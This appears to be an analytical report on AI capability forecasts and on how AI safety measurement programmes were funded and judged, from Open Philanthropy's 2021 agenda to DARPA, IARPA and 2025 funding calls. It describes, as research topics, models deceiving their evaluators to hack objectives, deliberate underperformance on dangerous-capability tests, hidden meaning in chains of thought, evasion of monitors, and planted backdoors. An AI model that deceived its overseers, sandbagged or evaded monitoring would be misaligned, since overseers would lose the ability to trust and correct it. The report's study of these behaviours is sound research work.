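More recent forecasts of capabilities have been closer to the outcomes. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

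| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
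| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half and Cybench scores by 20 points, but overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and people who answered late could take this into account. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

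Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in 2023, cites an analysis of 64 questions resolved by 2021 that found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded about 2025 had overestimated AI's capabilities. Those predictions were a biased sample, since people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make notable public predictions about the near future. The large underestimates of 2021 and 2022 may be specific to language models in those years.

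### Forecasts of safety properties are rare

Very few resolved forecasts from 2025 or 2026 concern robustness, reliability, monitorability or AI incidents. The closest are four questions in the 2025 survey about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models. These levels measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone build a weapon, so they are weak evidence of whether a model is reliable or hard to attack.

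| Would OpenAI raise its risk level? | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Not resolved |

On the three resolved questions, the median probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons, and Epoch AI thinks this was the main reason they underestimated that risk.

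Some respondents also expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results, which would have kept the published Cybench scores low. People who forecast a safety measure often have to predict what a developer will disclose as well as what its models will do. The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

Without forecasts, nobody can say whether recent changes in safety properties were faster or slower than expected. Two of these changes would have made good forecasting questions. The AI Security Institute's experts took far longer to break one leading model's biological safeguards than those of a model released six months earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

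*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. For safety properties, the organisers would have to fix the details of the test in advance, such as the number of attack attempts or the model used as a monitor. They could then test Steinhardt's interpretation by asking the same people to forecast several safety properties and several capabilities, with both language and vision in each set of questions.

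## What did the 2021 measurement agenda ask for and produce?

In October 2021, two months after Steinhardt's group commissioned its forecasting contest, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy offered to pay researchers to measure AI risks directly. The offer was part of its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which invited work on large neural networks. Open Philanthropy used "alignment" to mean making AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years.

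Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who explained the request, worried that AI systems more capable than people might acquire unintended goals and seek power to pursue them. They thought training on human feedback could fail to prevent this, because people may be unable to judge complex behaviour well enough to reward the right things, and a system may learn to deceive them. It may also behave well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in new conditions.

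The request covered four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Steinhardt wrote the detailed description of the measurement direction, with input from Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Open Philanthropy hoped that measurements would help guide later research and provide stronger arguments for worrying about particular risks. Steinhardt also wanted the measurements to serve as safety standards and encourage developers to invest more in safety.

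### Five things to measure

Reward models learn from people's judgements, and Steinhardt asked how quickly the number of judgements must grow as tasks become more complex. He suggested building a series of increasingly complex tasks and recording how much feedback a system needs before people reliably approve of its results. Researchers could define a task's complexity by the size of network needed to do it well. He also asked whether small errors in a reward model can cause large losses, and whether more capable systems amplify these errors.

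Objective hacking is scoring well on the stated reward in a way that nobody intended. Steinhardt was especially interested in systems that do this by deceiving their evaluators. He proposed comparing hurried crowd workers with more careful supervisors who would catch the deception. By varying supervisors' time or pay, researchers could measure how much supervision must improve as models become more capable. Oversight would be much cheaper if a slightly more attentive supervisor could steer a much more powerful model.

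The agenda also covered robust generalisation, or how well models cope with data that differs from their training data. Larger models usually did better on existing benchmarks, but Steinhardt suspected that this depended on training data that already covered the new conditions, and he cited early evidence that larger models did worse on some shifts. He wanted realistic tests outside the training data, preferably of systems that generate text or control robots. Most benchmarks tested single classifications, but he expected the largest risks to come from complex, coherent behaviour.

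A model shows intent misalignment if it understands a request and could give a better answer than it does. For example, a coding assistant told to write a correct function might do so after seeing a professional's code but write a buggy one after seeing a beginner's. An improvement after fine-tuning on the same task would not be evidence of misalignment, because the model may have learned something new.

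It is hard to prove that the model could have done better. Steinhardt suggested detecting the bugs with a simple function of the model's internal state, and thought success would be strong evidence that the model had the skill. As with other probes, though, this would not show that the model uses the information.

The last topic was capabilities that emerge unexpectedly. Steinhardt pointed out that performance improves with model size much faster on some tasks than on others. In published results for GPT-3, a fourfold increase in size raised a translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase raised accuracy on two-choice questions about everyday physics only from 65% to 85%. He wanted to know what explains such differences, and he wanted researchers to look for early signs of risky capabilities, such as deception, hacking, acquiring resources and modelling the training process.

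### How proposals would be judged

Steinhardt listed five criteria for judging proposals:

- **Looking ahead:** the work should help people understand future problems, for instance by measuring how a risk responds to model size or data.
- **Soundness:** the researchers should identify and reduce the limitations of their measurement.
- **Topicality:** the project should address a listed topic or otherwise bear on the long-term safety of large deep-learning systems.
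- **Rich data:** the data should be varied enough for the findings to apply elsewhere.
- **Good methods:** the researchers should check for noise, use baselines and controls, and compare their results with related measures.

The standard depended on what people already knew. If there were only anecdotes about a risk, any systematic study would be valuable. A careful search for deception would also be valuable, even if it found none.

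Steinhardt preferred risks that could get worse as models improve. Applicants who wanted to study a failure outside the listed topics had to argue that it would get worse over time. This favours problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves. By this standard, sycophancy would have been a better subject than the moral knowledge that the ETHICS benchmark tests.

But trends can reverse, as happened with TruthfulQA, which Steinhardt cited as an existing measure of misalignment. A proposal to study this risk would have looked well chosen in 2021, but the risk, as measured by TruthfulQA, later shrank as models became more capable.

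### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. It reported a total of $14,459,002, which it had raised to $15,700,072 by March 2024. The latest total, updated in May 2025, is $16,604,737, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* by Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Research direction | Named recipients |
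|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The two measurement grantees were David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. All three versions of the page list both, though other names appear in only some versions.

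The award pages don't break down the combined total by person or direction. If Open Philanthropy kept to its default limit of $1 million per proposal, and each grantee had one project, the two together received at most about 12% of the money. The pages' lists begin with "Recipients include", so they may be incomplete.

### What the two grantees published

The award pages don't describe the projects, so the main public evidence of what a grant paid for is the acknowledgements in researchers' papers. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Li and Wellman, compares 17 ways of producing agents that negotiate. Fourteen involve machine learning, and three are simple fixed strategies, such as always accepting an offer. Its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy and the US Army Research Office, but don't specify which Open Philanthropy grant supported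 the work.

In each game, two players bargain over a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to either player. Players who fail to reach a deal get nothing. Li and Wellman trained ten versions of each learning agent from different random starting points and simulated 20,000 games for each pairing.

Li and Wellman then tested each method against an equilibrium strategy, which is a best response to itself in the simulated results. A method's regret is how many points a player loses by using it instead of the equilibrium strategy when the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. In one version of the game, one method averaged 6.09 points across all opponents and another averaged 5.98, but the first method's regret was 0.48, about ten times the second's 0.045. They warn that success against weak opponents can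 distort an average score.

The study is a careful evaluation that fits Steinhardt's criteria on noise and baselines well, but it fits his topics poorly because it measures how well agents bargain, not whether they cause harm. The neural networks were also all about the same size, so the results don't show how anything changes with scale.

Wellman's group has done work closer to objective hacking. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied trading agents in a simulated market. A financial benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from trades, that determines the payout on other contracts. The manipulating agents did worse on their trades, but their gains from influencing the benchmark more than made up for it. Under natural assumptions, investors on the other side of the benchmark lost out.

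Wellman (2023), in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, told senators that the group's research showed an AI could learn such manipulation when its only objective was profit. This closely matches Steinhardt's description of a system that meets its stated objective in an unintended way. The research shows that the behaviour can occur but does not measure how the risk grows as agents become more capable. It is unclear whether the 2022 award paid for any of the research, because a version of the study appeared that same year and Wellman's work had focused on AI and finance for about a decade.

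An even earlier experiment resembles Steinhardt's proposed comparison of weak and strong supervisors. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that a trader placing misleading orders could adapt to evade a series of improving detectors, but that the manipulation became less effective. Wellman told the Senate committee that the manipulation might not always become less effective. The grant can't have paid for this experiment, which came before the request.

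Some of Wellman's other papers from these years present general methods for analysing games. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023), by Smith and Wellman, describes a way to find good strategies with less simulated play. Wellman's survey of the field, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), lists no funder in its acknowledgements. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) credits the Effective Altruism Foundation and the US National Science Foundation.

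McAllester's work under the grant is harder to identify. In January 2023 he published *On the Mathematics of Diffusion Models*, about a type of model widely used to generate images, but it is unclear whether the grant supported it. The paper is mathematical theory, which Steinhardt explicitly distinguished from measurement.

Open Philanthropy required each grantee to send it a progress report every six months and a final report at the end. None of the three versions of the award page includes an assessment of what the grants achieved.

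### Who measured the five topics?

Researchers have since worked on all five topics, but most of the measurements came from AI companies, other academics and independent organisations.

Steinhardt's main question about data for reward learning was how the amount needed grows with the complexity of the task. Aouad and colleagues' law for the amount of preference data does not answer it.

**Objective hacking.** Gao and colleagues measured how language models exploit flawed reward models, and OpenAI has tested whether monitors can detect cheating on coding tasks. Neither project measured the effect of giving human supervisors more time or money.

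**Robust generalisation.** McKenzie and colleagues' contest found tasks on which larger models did worse, and Howe and colleagues measured how model size affects resistance to attack. Chen and colleagues studied how a narrow flaw in training data spreads to other behaviour, which is closer to Steinhardt's concern about broad failures, but they still measured this mainly with multiple-choice answers.

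Steinhardt was looking for intent misalignment, where models fail to use their abilities for the user's benefit. OpenAI has tested for deliberate underperformance, which is more relevant than the inconsistency that Google's Humanity's First Exam measures, because inconsistency may come from random mistakes.

Universities, AI companies, METR and the AI Security Institute have given emergent capabilities a lot of attention. Snell and colleagues' method of predicting jumps in capability is a step towards the early warnings Steinhardt wanted.

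### Why were there so few measurement grants?

The award pages don't explain the small number or show how many applications there were in each direction, so explanations based on the proposals Open Philanthropy received are conjecture.

One possibility is that few people applied. Votes and comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, give weak evidence of low interest. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) collected the posts describing the four directions. The measurement post had a score of 20 and no comments, while the interpretability post had a score of 60 and 13 comments. But the post on human feedback scored only 22 and also had no comments, yet that direction had seven named recipients, so forum votes are a poor guide to who will apply or get a grant.

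Alternatively, many proposals may have fallen short of the criteria. Steinhardt wanted evidence about large models and future trends, which was difficult for university researchers to get in 2021. The publicly available language models that Open Philanthropy mentioned were GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, though it also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. The Pythia models, which researchers later used to compare models of different sizes, came out in 2023. The difficulty of getting this evidence could have both discouraged people from applying and weakened the proposals they sent, and the award pages don't include enough information to separate the two effects.

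There is better evidence that measurement also took place under other headings. The truthful AI direction invited benchmarks for truthfulness and honesty, so a proposal for such a benchmark could have been submitted there instead. Open Philanthropy's draft application form had applicants choose a research direction from a list, so the count would have depended partly on how they described their work.

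Several people funded under other headings later co-wrote measurement papers. David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, both interpretability grantees, co-wrote the MIB benchmark paper. Samuel Bowman, funded for work on human feedback, co-wrote the inverse-scaling paper, and Dan Klein, funded for work on truthful AI, worked with Snell on predicting emergent capabilities. These papers show that the grantees did such research, but not that the 2022 awards paid for it.

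Open Philanthropy also recommended separate grants for related work, including $1,111,000 for Steinhardt's group at Berkeley to study robustness, value learning and other topics, and $520,000 for research at the University of Toronto on understanding, predicting and controlling machine-learning systems. A further $1,071,000 was for a panel of experts to forecast potentially harmful AI capabilities, according to Good Ventures. These three grants total about $2.7 million, more than the two measurement grantees could have received under the default limit.

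## What have later programmes funded, and how were they judged?

Only two of the named grantees of the 2021 request worked on measurement. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy issued a call devoted entirely to measurement, seeking benchmarks that test how close agents built from language models can get to doing consequential real-world work.

### Benchmarks for agents

Experts disagreed about whether such agents would soon outperform people at nearly everything, and Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks couldn't resolve the disagreement. Most benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions. Others used games, whose connection to real work is debatable, or small tasks such as looking up a fact on the web. Even a perfect score on those tasks wouldn't show how close an agent was to replacing a professional.

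The call had three main criteria. A benchmark needed construct validity, so tasks from real professions were preferable to artificial ones. Its hardest tasks had to be consequential, meaning roughly that they would take an expert at least a few hours. Scores had to rise fairly continuously as agents improved, so that the benchmark could give advance warning. The funder said it wasn't sure how to achieve this, because scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50%.

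Open Philanthropy wanted to know what agents can do when they don't refuse, so its call funded measurements of capability. The call excluded tests of safety-relevant properties: resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, alignment, values and fairness.

It closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants, about 50% more than the 2021 request's total. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million for the Center for Open Science to test how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct research, and $547,452 for a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. A further $1,052,500 went to tests of whether agents can speed up AI research, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* (2024).

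Developers can also use a good test of useful work as a target. Open Philanthropy considered the argument that these benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. At least two of the grants went to professors who also develop agents.

The best evidence that the money was well spent is that government testers used some of the benchmarks it funded. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used two of them, LAB-Bench (which covers biological research) and Cybench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

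Neither benchmark stayed difficult for long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of five LAB-Bench categories, and the best score on Cybench more than doubled during 2025. The funder's idea of a consequential task, one that takes an expert several hours, was ambitious in 2023 but has also dated. By November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours.

### "Not on track"

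In early 2025 Coefficient Giving opened a second call, for work to improve capability evaluations, arguing that these were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Several companies and governments had come to favour if-then commitments, under which a developer must take a step such as pausing training if a model crosses a capability threshold. People who disagree about the future of AI can all accept such a commitment, but it works only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

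One of the three reasons for doubt given in the call was that existing benchmarks could rule out a serious risk but not show that one exists. A model that fails at Cybench is probably not a dangerous hacker, but success is much less informative, because Cybench doesn't test whether a model can discover the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw. The funder now wanted tasks that are hard for world-class experts and take them days or longer.

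The science of evaluation was also immature. Evaluators could measure what existing models could do but struggled to predict what the next one would do, or how much a finished model would gain from better tools and prompts. The call invited research on how each capability scales, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and how easily a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing.

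The remaining problem was that outside evaluators had little time with unreleased models, and tighter security would make access even harder. Coefficient Giving was willing to fund research on cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove the result of an outside test without handing over the model, though it said these would need significant breakthroughs.

Later events support parts of this diagnosis. METR ran short of tasks hard enough for the best models, and its reviewers said they could not be confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. However, the second example concerns alignment, which this call again left to others.

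### A broader call for safety research

Open Philanthropy's other call of early 2025, its *Request for Proposals*, did cover safety properties. It listed 21 research areas and offered about $40 million over five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest.

Research areas throughout the list involve measurement. They include finding inputs that make agents pursue goals their developers tried to prevent, testing whether monitoring can contain a misaligned model, estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to find by sampling, developing benchmarks for interpretability tools, and studying whether models' chains of thought contain hidden meaning. The call noted that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability outperformed methods that don't use a model's internals, and it asked for alternatives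 to sparse autoencoders.

Open Philanthropy said the list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew, and was not meant to be an objective ranking. It set no numerical targets for the research.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the call helped to more than triple the funder's annual spending on technical safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made over 200 grants. These totals include grants made outside the call, so they don't show how much of the planned $40 million Coefficient Giving spent. They also don't show what the researchers found.

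### Explaining decisions to users

Governments have run programmes with more formal tests. In 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme on explainable AI (XAI). Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, listed the questions people ask of an opaque system, such as why it did one thing and not another. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the planned final product as a library of software modules for building explainable systems.

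Total spending is unclear, but *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reports that a team led by the company Charles River Analytics had a contract worth close to $8 million.

The programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, according to Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers supervised 1,900 of them, and the rest did the experiments on their own, for example on a crowdsourcing site. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse.

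Turek gives no average effect on performance but reports some results from individual projects. A method that checks whether an image classifier uses the right evidence raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, removing between a tenth and a sixth of the errors. In another project, radiologists who saw example-based explanations predicted an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung better than they predicted the condition itself. To tell whether the explanations caused this, we would also need to know how well radiologists predict the algorithm's diagnosis without them.

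In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues on the Charles River team trained an agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player avoids enemies while covering a board. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. The researchers wanted to explain its moves by what it would have done in a different situation, for instance that it turned west because an enemy was ahead, but their software couldn't produce sensible explanations.

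After much debugging, the researchers suspected that the problem was the agent rather than the software. They removed enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general reason behind its moves for the researchers to explain. While trying to measure interpretability, they had found a lack of robustness that was not apparent from the game score.

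The team's final study used a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could hand half of their troops to an AI helper that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. After seeing explanations, players judged more accurately when the helper would do well, and they scored better. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version of the study had limited success because the game was too complex for players to learn how the helper behaved in an hour.

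### What the explanation studies measured

Improved user performance is much better evidence that explainable AI works than user satisfaction is. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review from the time of the programme, treats people's performance in actual use as a deciding test of whether explainable AI has succeeded. It adds that good explanations should let users predict what a system will do, including when it will be wrong.

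Much of the field has used easier measures. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls DARPA's guidelines an important focal point for research on explanations, and cites a review which found that many studies relied heavily on users' own ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. DARPA's researchers had checked nine questions about satisfaction using the content validity ratio,

(nₑ − N/2)/(N/2),

where N is the number of experts consulted and nₑ is how many of them consider a question essential. If nine of twelve experts do, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio is evidence that a question asks about satisfaction, but not that satisfied users have received a correct explanation.

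Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations from an assistant that teaches chess concepts. They concluded that most explanations raise user satisfaction regardless of quality or correctness. DARPA's finding that people prefer systems with explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were good. The StarCraft result is stronger evidence because misleading explanations would probably have lowered the players' scores.

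### Defending against deception

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) set out a 48-month programme with three aims: to develop a theory of what makes machine learning vulnerable, to create defences against broad classes of attack, and to find a realistic way to test those defences. An organisation chosen to work on theory or defences could not also work on the evaluation.

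The tests were to cover images plus either audio or video. They were also to include physical changes, such as stickers on a street sign, and to record the time and computing power each defence used. This improved on the usual practice of slightly altering the pixels of a digital image.

Under the plan, DARPA relied only on published attacks, including any that came out during the programme, and told teams not to invent new ones. This was an important weakness because the tests could make a defence look stronger than it was.

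GARD had delivered its testing tools by the time it ended. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a benchmark dataset and training materials, all open to the public. DARPA (2021) notes that the toolbox originated outside the programme, which expanded it, so GARD is not solely responsible for its popularity.

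It is less clear how well the defences worked. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and quotes Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, calling the defences state of the art, but gives no success rate. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

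In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said that no single defence would stay perfect forever. He hoped that developers would share a common set of tools, so that a new defence could spread quickly after each new attack. That goal is reasonable, but more modest than the "guaranteeing" in the programme's name.

### Hidden backdoors and safety guarantees

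IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used its TrojAI programme to fund work on detecting backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. NIST prepared collections of models with and without backdoors and kept some of them hidden from the teams. The teams submitted detection software, NIST ran it on the hidden models, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard.

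NIST knew the correct answers because it had planted the backdoors, and teams couldn't tune their software directly to the hidden models. As with the "sleeper agent" experiments, though, success on planted backdoors might not carry over to a real attacker's backdoors.

DARPA and IARPA also combined their programmes. Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool that helps a person look for signs of a backdoor in an image classifier. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using it did better than the automated systems alone. The researchers also found that a backdoor could be activated without its exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it.

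The US National Science Foundation took a more theoretical approach in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme it launched with Open Philanthropy in 2023. Researchers had to support any claim of safety with a mathematical proof or with analysis backed by experiments. The foundation chose projects by having outside scientists review the proposals, which can establish that a plan is sound but not that the resulting system is safe.

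### Larger sums in 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants. Those projects have run for less than a year, so it is too early to judge them by their findings.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025, and estimates a figure of $20 million for 2026. Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and other funders together committed more than $30 million to FAR.AI in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI later published the leaderboard that estimates what it costs to break each company's safeguards.

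Coefficient Giving has grown far larger than all of these. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new researchers. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The 2024 and 2025 figures are higher than those in the chief executive's letter because they cover more than technical research.

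The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. That is four times the planned budget of the 2025 technical call. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, received more than $70 million over two years.

Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Less review before each grant makes assessment afterwards more important. The funder says progress on the problem matters more than how much money it directs, but it treats the amount as a sign that it is finding good opportunities.

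### What each way of judging can establish

| Programme | What it was to measure or improve | Money | Main output | How it was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks, 2023 | Agents' ability to do consequential work | $25 million | New benchmarks | Use by government testers |
| Technical safety call, 2025 | 21 areas of safety research | About $40 million planned | Grants to researchers | By the funder's staff, before funding |
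| DARPA's XAI | Whether explanations help users | Close to $8 million for one team | User studies and software | User studies, most of them unsupervised |
| DARPA's GARD | Robustness to deceptive inputs | $10 million requested for 2024 | Testbed, toolbox and dataset | Separate evaluators, then adoption |
| IARPA's TrojAI | Detection of hidden backdoors | Unclear | Detection software | Contest on hidden models |
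| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Evidence that systems are safe | $20 million | Academic research | Peer review of proposals |

TrojAI had the strictest test in the table. A contest with hidden data can show which method works best and, if the organisers set a target beforehand, whether any method is good enough. Such a contest needs a problem with known answers, so it suits detecting planted backdoors better than judging whether a model's reasoning is honest.

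A separate evaluation team removes researchers' temptation to choose flattering tests, but it doesn't fix errors in the design that the funder gave everyone, such as GARD's restriction to published attacks.

Adoption is evidence that somebody finds a tool useful. The government institutes had their own experts and could have ignored Cybench, so their decision to use it is some evidence of its value. But testers may adopt a benchmark because nothing better exists, and its popularity doesn't establish that a high score means danger. Citations are even weaker evidence, because a flawed measure can be as influential as a good one, as happened with the satisfaction questionnaires that spread through research on explanations.

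Some funders doubt that early research should have to meet fixed measures. In his letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that many of its most important grantees did not look important at first. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. A first-year target for research output might have ended the project.

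The Amidar experiment also supports this view. It failed if judged by the number of good explanations it produced, but its most valuable finding was that the agent had nothing to explain, a result no one had thought to set as a target. A fixed measure can also push researchers towards whatever is easiest to improve, and user satisfaction was easy to improve.

But success stories chosen afterwards can't show how often speculative grants succeed. A funder could write the same letter whether one in ten of its speculative grants produced a MATS or only one in a thousand did, though the first would be a very good record and the second might not be. The argument is also weaker for measurement than for other early research, because other researchers can soon check whether a new measurement gives the same number when repeated and whether it predicts anything about the next model. Funders could leave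 the research free of targets and still publish each grant's aims and results, including those of grants that came to nothing.
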